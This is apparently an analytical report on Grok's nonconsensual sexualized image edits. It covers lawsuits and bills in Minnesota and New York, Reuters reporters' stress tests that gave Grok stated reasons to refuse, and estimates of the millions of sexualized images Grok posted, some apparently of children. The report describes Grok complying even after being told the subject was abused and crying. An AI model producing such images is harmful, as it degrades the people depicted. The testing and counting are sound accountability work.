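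xAI further objects that the law bans pictures to which the subject has agreed. The state answers that consenting adults can take nude photographs with a camera, which leaves them a simple alternative in most cases.

The lack of any knowledge requirement may matter more to AI companies. xAI says the law punishes even a provider that prohibits nudification and enforces the prohibition. Minnesota cited the company's own enforcement figures for 2026 against it, which show that xAI had already suspended 50,000 accounts and alerted the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 70,000 times. Those figures show that xAI knew of widespread misuse, but also that it was acting against it. Under this law, a company whose filter rarely fails is as liable for each failure as a company with no filter would be. Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's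 First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable.

For pictures that are never shared, the most relevant dispute is over when the harm occurs. xAI accepts that the state may act against the nonconsensual sharing of fake nudes, and points to the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's own deepfake law as less restrictive ways to do it. Minnesota says the harm begins when the software makes the picture, and that Grok already disseminates it by delivering it to the user. Laws against sharing help only after someone finds the picture, so a right to demand removal does little for a victim who doesn't know the picture exists. Criminal penalties also require an identifiable offender. One witness told legislators that a trusted friend had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account to make pornography of her, and had also targeted more than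 80 other women.

No court has yet ruled on these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", and that the company had waited almost three months, which suggested it did not fear irreparable harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He left the First Amendment question open (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). By then, the US Justice Department had filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

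On 2 October, two weeks before Menin questioned SpaceXAI, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the appeal continues. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually weigh a party's chance of winning before granting such an order, so it is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

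*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI altered Grok in Minnesota after the ban took effect. Minnesota's brief cites a company declaration that xAI could switch off an image-editing feature selectively. xAI could apparently block a class of edits in one state when each violation might cost it $500,000, though doing so may also stop harmless edits.

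### Intro. 504

The New York City bill Intro. 504 would cover manipulated media whether or not it is sexual. According to the official summary on intro.nyc, elected officials and candidates could notify the owner of a generative AI system in writing that they do not authorize the system to produce manipulated audio, photos or videos with their likeness. The owner would then have to prevent the system from producing them. A violation would be a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $2,500 per depiction, and officials could ask a court for an order against the use of their image. The bill exempts media processed by a third party over which the owner has no control.

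Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams introduced the bill on 29 January 2026. In late November it was still "Laid Over in Committee", meaning the committee had put off a vote. A New York State Assembly bill from January 2025, *An Act to amend the general business law*, also addresses unauthorized AI depictions of public officials.

If Intro. 504 had been law and Menin had sent SpaceXAI a notice, the bill would have covered a picture edited from her headshot, whatever she was wearing in it. Her demonstration would have been an odd test of the bill, because she would have been requesting a picture she had told the company not to make. The summary doesn't mention an exception for officials who depict themselves. The bill would not protect a teacher or a student, because only officeholders and candidates could send a notice.

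The bill's breadth is also its main constitutional weakness. According to BKReader, Williams defended the bill by saying that AI can make officials appear to say or do things they never did. But the summary does not limit the ban to deceptive pictures and mentions no exception for satire. A mayor could apparently stop an AI system from drawing the mayor as a toddler by sending one letter, although people could still draw the cartoon by hand.

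Intro. 293, a narrower bill that Menin sponsored, would have prohibited manipulated media that falsely showed local candidates' speech or actions within 60 days of a city election. The city's Campaign Finance Board supported the bill's aim but warned that the draft might face First Amendment challenges, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 293* (2024). Intro. 504 appears to lack both the falsehood requirement and the time limit, so it seems more open to the same challenge.

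An exception for satire would help, but an AI company would have to apply it automatically, before anyone saw the picture. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a privately funded research group, said of a Minnesota deepfake law that the line between satire and deception "is impossible to draw in advance" (quoted in ICLE's *Minnesota's Deepfake Crackdown Foreshadows Legal Clashes*). A bill limited to sexual images of any real person would raise this problem far less often and would also protect people who hold no office.

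### Three pictures under each rule

Suppose a user gives Grok a photograph of a clothed adult in New York who has not consented, and Grok returns a realistic edit showing the person either in a bikini or nude. The user may post the picture or keep it private.

| Rule | Bikini picture, posted | Nude picture, posted | Either picture, never shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy of August 2026 | Probably forbids it | Forbids it | Same answers, since sharing is irrelevant |
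| X's pledge of 14 January 2026 | The Grok account on X should refuse to make it | The Grok account on X should refuse to make it | No protection on the website or app |
| Take It Down Act | Does not apply | Crime if the act's conditions hold; removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Does not apply unless the user threatens to publish a nude |
| New York Penal Law, section 245.15 | Does not apply | Misdemeanor if the user intends harm | Does not apply |
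| New York Civil Rights Law, section 52-c | Does not apply | Allows a lawsuit over a video; doubtful for a still | Does not apply |
| Minnesota's ban (on hold, and only if the case has a link to Minnesota) | Forbids the company to make it, on the state's reading | Forbids the company to make it | Same answers, since sharing is irrelevant |
| Intro. 504 (not passed) | Forbids it if the person is an official or candidate who gave notice | Same | Same |

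The person in the photograph has the least protection when someone makes a bikini picture in the Grok app and never posts it. Neither the Take It Down Act nor the two New York sections forbid that, so the main rule against it is SpaceXAI's own policy, which the company can change. Those laws don't apply to a nude picture either until the user shares it or threatens to.

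## What repeated tests of Grok found

When someone privately tries to edit another person's photograph in the Grok app, that person's main protection is Grok's refusal. Only one newsroom appears to have published both how often Grok complied and how often it refused, and its figures date from January 2026.

### The Reuters test

Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February 2026. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, had uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, sometimes in swimwear. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the test and its results.

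The reporters tested Grok in two rounds. It produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts (82 percent) on 14–16 January and in 29 of 43 (67 percent) on 27–28 January.

The test began on the day X made its pledge, which covered only the public Grok account. The Independent reports that this account no longer produced "the same flood" of sexualized pictures, but that the chatbot still made them on request. The reporters who ran the test therefore probably used Grok in private. If so, the results show how Grok behaved where the pledge didn't apply, not that X broke the pledge.

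To give Grok reasons to refuse, the reporters also invented stories in which the photographs showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edit. In some stories the person was shy, self-conscious about their body, or a victim of abuse. One London reporter uploaded a picture of a male colleague and said the colleague would hate the result, then asked for something more humiliating and added that the colleague had been abused as a child. Grok complied, and kept complying after the reporter wrote that the man had seen the pictures and was crying.

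Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague has no reason to tell the software so. The reporters' prompts did reveal harmful intent, so even a filter that reads only the user's words could have caught them more easily than usual, which makes it more striking how often Grok complied. The test also casts doubt on the company's later claim that determined abusers had got around its safeguards, since the reporters gave Grok clear reasons to refuse.

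It is harder to tell whether the warnings had any effect. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in mid-January, the reporter had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade the person. These figures leave out the ten failed attempts. If all ten included a vulnerability warning, Grok complied with 31 of 41 such requests, and if none did, it complied with all of them, so the success rate was between 76 and 100 percent. By the same reasoning, the rate for requests that announced an intent to degrade was at least 63 percent (17 of 27). For requests without a vulnerability warning, the rate could have been anywhere from 58 to 100 percent, so the warnings may have made no difference.

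### What counted as a success or a failure

The reporters often couldn't tell why an attempt had failed. Sometimes Grok returned nothing or a generic error message, and sometimes it returned pictures of different people who looked AI-generated. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven replies. If that number covers both rounds, as it seems to, Grok openly refused 7 percent of the 98 requests, and another 17 failed in other ways.

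A generic error may mean that a filter blocked the finished picture, or only that a server was busy, which isn't a safeguard because the user can try again a minute later. Replacing the person with an invented one protects the person in the photograph, whether or not the developers intended it. Counting all of these as failures to produce the picture is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often a user gets it, but that count would overstate how often Grok recognized an abusive request.

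Deciding which pictures counted as successes also took some judgment. The Independent mentions no written scoring rules or outside judge, and a humiliating pose isn't always sexual. But even if a stricter judge had rejected five of the 45 as borderline, the mid-January rate would still have been 73 percent.

The reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and it produced neither, so the test does not show how Grok handles requests for explicit images. The company could therefore accept both success rates and still maintain that its safeguards reliably blocked explicit images.

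xAI didn't make that argument. It repeatedly sent a standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies", which disputes no particular figure. Neither xAI nor X answered detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the two rounds of tests. If the reporters gave xAI enough detail to find their requests, it could have checked the counts against its own records, so its failure to dispute them is mild evidence that they were right.

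### How precise the success rates are

Fifty-five attempts is a small sample, and another 55 would probably give a somewhat different result. If Grok's true success rate on such requests is p and the attempts are independent, the rate observed in n attempts typically differs from p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). The observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p in about 95 percent of samples.

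A method called the Wilson interval uses this in reverse. It keeps every value of p that lies close enough to the observed rate:

|0.818 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/55)

The 95 percent interval for mid-January is about 70 to 90 percent. For late January, with 29 successes in 43 attempts, it is 53 to 80 percent.

The two intervals overlap, and the fall of 14 percentage points between the rounds may be due to chance. A standard calculation puts the true change between a fall of 32 points and a rise of 3. Reuters likewise could not determine whether changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness explained the lower rate. The second round therefore does not prove either that xAI had improved its safeguards or that it had done nothing. Even that round's results are hard to reconcile with a true rate below half.

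The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts were not independent. Nine reporters made all of them, averaging about six each in mid-January, and some were follow-up prompts in a conversation where Grok had already complied. If each reporter's results had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the 55 attempts would be about as informative as 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 64 to 92 percent.

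These intervals apply only to requests like the ones the reporters made. Applying the results to other photographs, instructions or users adds error that the intervals don't include and that a larger sample of the same requests wouldn't remove.

The Reuters figure could be too high for women, because six of the nine reporters were men and Grok may treat women's photographs more strictly. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which a reporter for The Verge found that Grok readily removed clothing from photographs of himself. The headline's "maybe" is fair, because a test on one man can't show that Grok protects women. If two thirds of the Reuters requests concerned men and succeeded 90 percent of the time, and the rest concerned women and succeeded 66 percent of the time, the overall rate would be 82 percent,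 just as in the test. Women are the main targets on X, according to the Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. A breakdown of the Reuters results by sex would help to settle this, but The Independent's account doesn't include one.

Grok's overall success rate also depends on how often users make each type of request. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) classified the requests behind nonconsensual intimate images that Grok had made on X. It found that 60.4 percent asked for a more revealing picture, 20.2 percent asked for a change of pose or angle, and 5.2 percent asked to replace clothing with swimwear. The categories overlap, and the sample includes only requests that produced an image, so these figures don't show how common each type is among all attempts. They do suggest that the swimwear edits newsrooms tend to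 test are a small part of what users ask for, and Grok could refuse the other requests more or less often.

A success rate also doesn't measure how many people try to make such images. A system that complies with 82 percent of a thousand attempts makes 820 pictures, while one that complies with 5 percent of a million makes 50,000.

### How rival chatbots answered

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. None produced an image, and they typically replied with warnings about nonconsensual content. One ChatGPT reply cited ethical and privacy guidelines, and one from Llama mentioned the distress such content could cause a survivor of sexual violence. Meta and OpenAI told Reuters they had rules or safeguards against this use. Alphabet didn't respond.

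The Independent's account doesn't give the number of requests each rival received. But even if a rival received only ten independent requests and all of them failed, the upper end of its 95 percent interval would be about 31 percent. That is well below the lower end of either Grok interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The comparison is probably the most useful part of the investigation because it shows that other companies had already found ways to refuse the requests that Grok carried out. xAI therefore can't plausibly say that refusing them was technically impossible.

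The reporters' invented stories may have made Grok's rivals look safer than they are. The rivals cited consent when they refused, but the reporters had told them that consent was missing. The comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to a user who uploads a photograph and asks for swimwear without mentioning consent.

It would also help to know how the same systems handled harmless edits, since a chatbot that refuses every edit of a person would get a perfect score here. The Reuters reporters could have asked each system to change the color of a jacket in the same photographs to see how often Grok's rivals refused harmless requests too.

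Virginia makes a similar comparison in its lawsuit, arguing that most major AI developers designed their products so that people could not use them to make sexualized images. Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon suits draw heavily on news outlets' investigations. Their agreement with the Reuters test therefore adds little independent support.

The Guardian's headscarf test was less favorable to Grok's rivals, because ChatGPT and Gemini also ended up making the edit. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's Claude replied that it could not make or edit images, but that it would not remove someone's hijab from a photograph anyway. That reply can't show how well a safeguard works, because Claude could not have made the picture even if it had agreed. All four companies declined to comment.

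The headscarf test doesn't contradict the Reuters comparison, because a company could reasonably have weaker filters for an edit that isn't sexual. But a product can block one kind of unwanted edit and allow another, so the rivals' clean record in January doesn't guarantee that they block every kind.

### Grok on X, on the website and in the app

Other newsrooms tried more versions of Grok but didn't publish counts. On 26 January, CBS News asked Grok to show a consenting reporter in revealing swimwear. Its article *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reports that this worked in both the free Grok app and the Grok tool for verified users on X.

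CBS News tested the app on a device in Britain and used a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from another country, to simulate users in Belgium and the United States. The app complied in each case. X had promised to block such requests in places where the pictures are illegal. The result doesn't rule out differences by country, because a company can also determine a user's country from the account or the phone, which a VPN doesn't change.

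Grok's written reply was that it did not know who was in the photograph and so treated the edit as fiction. Such a rule would be alarming, because it would protect recognizable people and almost no one else. But chatbots generate explanations of their own behavior the same way they generate any other text, so this one may not match how the filters work. If it does, the CBS News result is weak evidence of how Grok would treat a photograph of a well-known politician, whom it might recognize. xAI sent CBS News the same three-word reply it had sent Reuters.

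Engadget reports that The Verge's reporter got Grok to remove clothing from his photographs in the app, in the chatbot interface on X, and on the website, without having to pay.

These findings seem to conflict with reports that Grok on X had become stricter. The Times found in January that, after the new limits, Grok on X largely ignored requests for bikini pictures but still made some pictures in other swimwear. A likely explanation is that X has two versions of Grok, a public account that answers in posts anyone can see and a private chat window. X's pledge referred to "the Grok account", while The Verge's reporter used the chat interface. CBS News mentions only a "tool" for verified users, which may have been that interface too. If so, the company had restricted the version that journalists and regulators could easily watch and left the private one much as it was.

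AI Forensics found a gap between Grok on X and the other two versions, which could produce even full nudity and sexual acts. That finding concerns what the software can make, not how often requests to edit real people's photographs succeed. The group's percentages for X are shares of the images Grok had already made, so they exclude refused requests. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that most of the user-made Grok content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. Such a share can be high even if Grok refuses most sexual requests, as long as enough people make them.

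The table sets the tests side by side. Only the Reuters rounds have a success rate.

| Test | Date | Version of Grok | Attempts | Success rate | Standard for "sexualized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, first round | 14–16 January 2026 | Chatbot, probably in private | 55 | 82% (interval 70–90%) | Sexually provocative or humiliating picture; no request for full nudity |
| Reuters, second round | 27–28 January 2026 | Chatbot, probably in private | 43 | 67% (interval 53–80%) | Same |
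| CBS News | 26 January 2026 | Tool for verified users on X; free app | Not published | Unknown; complied in both | Revealing swimwear |
| The Verge, as told by Engadget | After the January restrictions | App; chat interface on X; website | Not published | Unknown; complied in all three | Removal of clothing, one man's photographs |
| The Guardian, as told by Bot Mutiny | Reported 1 October 2026 | Not specified | One picture | Unknown; complied | Not sexual: removal of a headscarf from an AI-generated woman |

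Nobody has published the most useful comparison, which is how often Grok complies with the same requests on its public X account, in the private chat on X, on the website and in the app. With 50 attempts in each, a newsroom could distinguish a version that complies 80 percent of the time from one that complies 20 percent of the time with very little doubt.

CBS News reports that the European Commission was investigating Grok's integration into X but not the standalone app, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies only to designated platforms. Testers found the app at least as permissive as Grok on X.

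### Whether the January rates still applied in October

The Council hearing took place more than eight months after Reuters' second round of tests. In that time xAI rewrote its policy, changed Grok in at least one state and moved its developer documentation to newer image models. The company says it tightened its safeguards, but a new model could also follow instructions more faithfully, including abusive ones. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Grok became more or less likely to produce abusive images.

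Evidence from the months in between is weaker. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) relays a WIRED investigation from June, which found such pictures on Grok's own platform. There is no count of failed attempts to make them, and some of the pictures may have been old. *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had issued preliminary findings on xAI and had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. This criticism of what xAI had shown the commissioner is weaker than a finding that the limits failed, which would have required a test.

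The Guardian's October test is the only one close to the hearing, and its single picture can't show whether the Reuters rates had changed. Repeating the January requests with the same photographs would be the best way to find out, but a sample of the original size might miss a real improvement. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 67 percent, a newsroom would need about 130 independent attempts before the change and 130 after it. A fall from 82 to 5 percent, which is closer to what "rigorous protections" should achieve, would be obvious after twenty attempts.

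## How many sexualized images Grok has published

Journalists sent Grok about a hundred requests in the newsroom tests, while ordinary users sent it millions. Because the @Grok account on X replies publicly, researchers could collect the images it posted and estimate how many were sexualized. The totals count users' successful requests but leave out those Grok refused.

### The wave of December 2025 and January 2026

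Grok had been able to edit photographs in public for months before the wave. xAI added editing to the @Grok account around April 2025 and in July gave it a new model that preserved faces better, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23–24 December, X put an "Edit Image" button on pictures across the platform, including other people's. On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized picture of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16.

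Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. A syndicated version of the article, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (The New York Times), put the peak at nearly 600,000 images a day. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company faced a backlash from governments around the world by 6 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January.

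Musk's post fits the timing of the surge better than the new editing button does, though the button may have advertised the function. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) links the surge to the button. But the Canadian commissioner found that the button took users to Grok's own website and that the edited image appeared on X only if they posted it. The Times counted pictures posted by the @Grok account, which had accepted editing requests since the spring.

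X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had disguised their requests in innocuous words. AI Forensics found that simple, direct instructions were enough. Users probably made both kinds of request, but deliberate evasion is unlikely to explain most of the pictures unless the disguised wording spread very widely.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the group's first report on the wave, also shows how users reached other people's photographs. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok, 95.3 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies were under somebody else's post. These figures include ordinary questions to the chatbot. In at least a quarter of the posts, the user asked for an image.

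### The New York Times estimate

The Times took its total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It analyzed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, using one AI model to find the images that contained women and another to classify whether those were sexual. The article links to Grounding DINO, which locates objects in pictures, and to OpenAI's moderation tool, so these were probably the two models. The newspaper also checked a selection by hand.

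It concluded that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million posts, or about 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. The article calls this estimate conservative but gives no written definition of "sexual" and no margin of error.

In a random sample this large, the 95 percent margin of error from chance would be only 0.13 percentage points, or about 6,000 images in 4.4 million. The error from the two models' mistakes could easily be larger. The sample also left out 31 December and 8 January, when users may have asked for a different mix of pictures.

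### The estimate of 3 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualized if it realistically showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with certain other sexual content. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the full definition.

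The center's figures, which appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, allow a reader to follow the estimate from sample to total. The center found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.975 percent

It applied that share to all the images Grok had made in the period, a total it rounds to 4.6 million. The unrounded figure must have been about 4,621,334, because that is the number that gives the published result:

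0.64975 × 4,621,334 ≈ 3,002,712

Eleven days contain 15,840 minutes, so this comes to 190 sexualized images a minute. The center also found 101 sexualized images of apparent children, or 0.505 percent of the sample, which gives an estimate of 23,338 by the same method.

The main figure has a 95 percent margin of sampling error of about 0.66 percentage points, or 31,000 images, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures, and its interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

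The classifier adds more uncertainty. The center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which achieved an F1 score of 95 percent, according to Red Hot Cyber. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that really belong in the category) with recall (the share of images in the category that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The true total equals the flagged total multiplied by the classifier's precision and divided by its recall. If both are 95 percent, the false alarms and misses cancel out and 3.0 million is right. But a precision of 91 percent and a recall of 99.5 percent give the same F1 score and a total of about 2.7 million, while swapping the two values gives 3.3 million. The uncertainty from the classifier could therefore be about nine times the sampling error.

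The center checked by hand every image the model had flagged as showing a child. This should have removed most false alarms, but it could not find images of children that the model had missed.

### Why the two totals differ

Most of the 1.2 million difference arises because the Times counted only images of women, while the center also counted those of men and children. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost 2 million of the center's 3 million images showed women. The remaining 1 million or so, which the Times did not try to count, presumably showed mostly men, since the center estimated that about 23,000 showed children.

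The remaining difference is less than 200,000. The center counted about 220,000 more images in total, partly because it started two days earlier. If 41 percent of those extra images were sexualized pictures of women, they would account for about 90,000 of the difference. The two extra days alone probably added fewer than that, because Grok had averaged only about 35,000 images of all kinds a day before Musk's post. Different data and rounding could explain the rest of the extra images.

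Classifier errors could easily account for the remaining difference of about 100,000 images. The two definitions may also have treated swimwear differently. The estimates of the share of all images that sexualized women are very close, at 41 percent for the Times and no more than 43 percent for the center.

The two teams used different samples and different classifiers, so their agreement makes both estimates more credible. However, Engadget's account suggests that the center, like the other team, relied on an analytics service. If both used the same one, any error in its count of Grok's posts would affect both estimates.

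### Other counts and the people depicted

Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images, which Grok made for 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, provides a third check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite classified 53 percent of the images as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 percent of those people as appearing to be women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43 percent of the images, again close to the Times's share. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Bouchaud did not claim that the sample represented all of Grok's output.

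The figures match much less closely for children. Among the images in which someone appeared to be 18 or younger, Bouchaud identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the whole sample. The center's share was more than three times as high. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the center used a wider definition and most of Bouchaud's images predate the height of the wave. But the estimate of 23,000 is clearly less certain than the estimate of 3 million.

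Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes, examined 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The center's estimate works out at more than 11,000 an hour. But TechSpot reports that Oh calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized, a higher share than the center's. If both of Oh's figures describe the same day, Grok made about 190,000 images that day, far below the average of 490,000 a day in the Times's data. Oh may have captured only part of the account's output.

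The lowest early figure came from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made material. It found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December, which Indicator reports as a "conservative" estimate. Copyleaks counted only images in the stream it observed, and only nonconsensual ones, a narrower category than the center's.

The center's sample included famous women, among them singers, actresses, and politicians such as Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. But Gemini recognized public figures in only 6 percent of all Bouchaud's images, including those that were not sexualized. The Times found influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as people who appeared to be everyday users of X.

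### What happened after the January restrictions

On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it also stopped the @Grok account that day from answering requests that would sexualize identifiable people. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. Most of the drop therefore came before X's public pledge of 14 January could have had much effect. Verified users made 22 percent of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

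The number of sexualized images probably fell even faster than their share, because Grok was posting fewer pictures. If the total had halved (an invented figure) while the sexualized share fell from 53 to 10 percent, the number of sexualized images would have dropped by 91 percent. A group of 35 attorneys general agreed that the limited measures "appear to have reduced the volume", according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. They still asked the company to show that its safeguards were effective and would last.

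In March 2026, X itself told the Canadian commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, a surprisingly modest drop. X may have counted only pictures that broke its rules, or compared different dates. The commissioner objected that X had not given the starting number, so nobody could work out how many violations remained.

xAI gave no figures on whether its measures had worked on the app and website. It told the commissioner that on 14 January it had extended them to all users of those versions and of the private chat on X. On the same day, Reuters began the test in which Grok complied with 82 percent of requests, so either the measures did not work or they did not cover the kind of picture the reporters asked for.

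*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* reports the most careful later count, which covers 19 February to 27 March. Researchers at Delft University of Technology repeatedly sampled the @Grok account's latest public replies and gathered about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 included an image that Grok had made. An AI model examined the 50,041 conversations whose images were still available and flagged 2,643 in which a user had apparently asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of those the model had examined.

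The 65 percent and 3 percent figures measure different things, so they are poor evidence of a decline. The center counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear, while the Delft team counted an image only if the request was explicit and the result matched it. The Delft team also had no data from before the restrictions and said it could not tell whether the problem had grown or shrunk. AI Forensics used the same basic standard before and after the restrictions, so its figures are much better evidence of a decline.

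The human reviewer rejected 42 percent of what the Delft model had flagged. The January estimates relied mainly on models, so they should be treated with some caution, although judging whether someone is wearing swimwear is easier than judging what a user asked for and whether the person is real. The Delft estimate could also be too low, because some images were missing and X or its users may have deleted the worst ones. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8 percent.

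| Count | Period | Material examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images | Sexualized image of a woman | At least 41%; 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Realistic sexualized image of anyone, including in swimwear | 65%; 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | Person in minimal attire | 53%; no total |
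| Oh, as told by Bloomberg and TechSpot | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by @Grok | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" image | 85%; 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images posted by @Grok | Person in minimal attire | Below 10%; no total |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations | Granted request for an intimate image of a real person | About 3%; no total |

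The Delft cases all come from the public account that X had promised to restrict, and they date from the weeks after that promise. Many involved more revealing clothing, so the restriction had not stopped all such edits. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the period and on at least one day exceeded 6 percent of image conversations.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of those who had asked Grok for images, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* similarly found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse in data from 7 January. Suspending such accounts could quickly remove many pictures, though their owners could open new accounts.

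According to the Delft paper, about 81 percent of the people in the pictures were feminine-presenting. The AI model classed 23 percent as private individuals and 5 percent as politicians, but it assigned the right public role in only 52 percent of the cases the researchers checked. The 81 percent figure is therefore much more reliable than the split between private and public people.

### What WIRED found in June

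By June 2026, WIRED had reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's own website, Grok.com, and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women, according to IBTimes UK. The women included US Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the images and videos were animated or obviously synthetic, while others looked like photographs or filmed footage.

The website did not show when users had made these items. Some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, but the items themselves may have been older. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but soon removed the material from the site and the links to it from X.

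WIRED's finding proves that explicit deepfakes of real women remained on a site the company controlled five months after its pledge. The high share, dozens in a few hundred links, can't be used to estimate how many others existed, because somebody had chosen to make these links public and IBTimes UK does not describe how WIRED selected them.

Researchers also told WIRED that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced "undressing" edits of real people, and that fewer such images were appearing on X. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that month that the number of images had fallen but that they were still available, according to FIPA (2026).

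### Private images, refusals and consent

The large counts cover only public posts, so they miss whatever users make and keep in the app, on the website or in the private chat on X. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes users had made in the app and on the website, xAI said it had no reliable way to count them. Abusive editing may therefore have moved out of public view after January and declined less than the public counts did.

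Private use could be large. *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure doesn't separate edits of real people from pictures of invented ones, so it can't be used to estimate how many sexualized images of real people Grok has made.

The counts also leave out refused requests, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Thirty abusive images could come from 35 attempts or from 600. The Delft team looked for abusive requests only in conversations where Grok had produced an image. Searching the rest of the team's 2 million conversations for requests that Grok declined or ignored might give the first success rate drawn from ordinary use, at least for the public account.

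The January totals also don't show how many images were made without consent. The center did not examine users' instructions, so its count of 3 million includes pictures of invented people and of users who had edited their own photographs. If someone asked Grok to brighten the sky in a beach photograph, the result could count as sexualized because of the swimwear already in it. Calling all 3 million images "nonconsensual" would therefore be wrong, although the Times and Bouchaud both describe many users altering other people's photographs.

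The Delft researchers tried to separate the cases by how users described the person in the picture. In 57 of the 1,526 cases the user claimed to be that person, and in the other 1,469 the user was asking about someone else. A few of the people in those 1,469 cases may have agreed to the edit, and some of the 57 users may have lied. Excluding the 57 cases lowers the share of conversations with an abusive result only from 3.05 to 2.94 percent.

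## What insiders, people depicted and prosecutors allege

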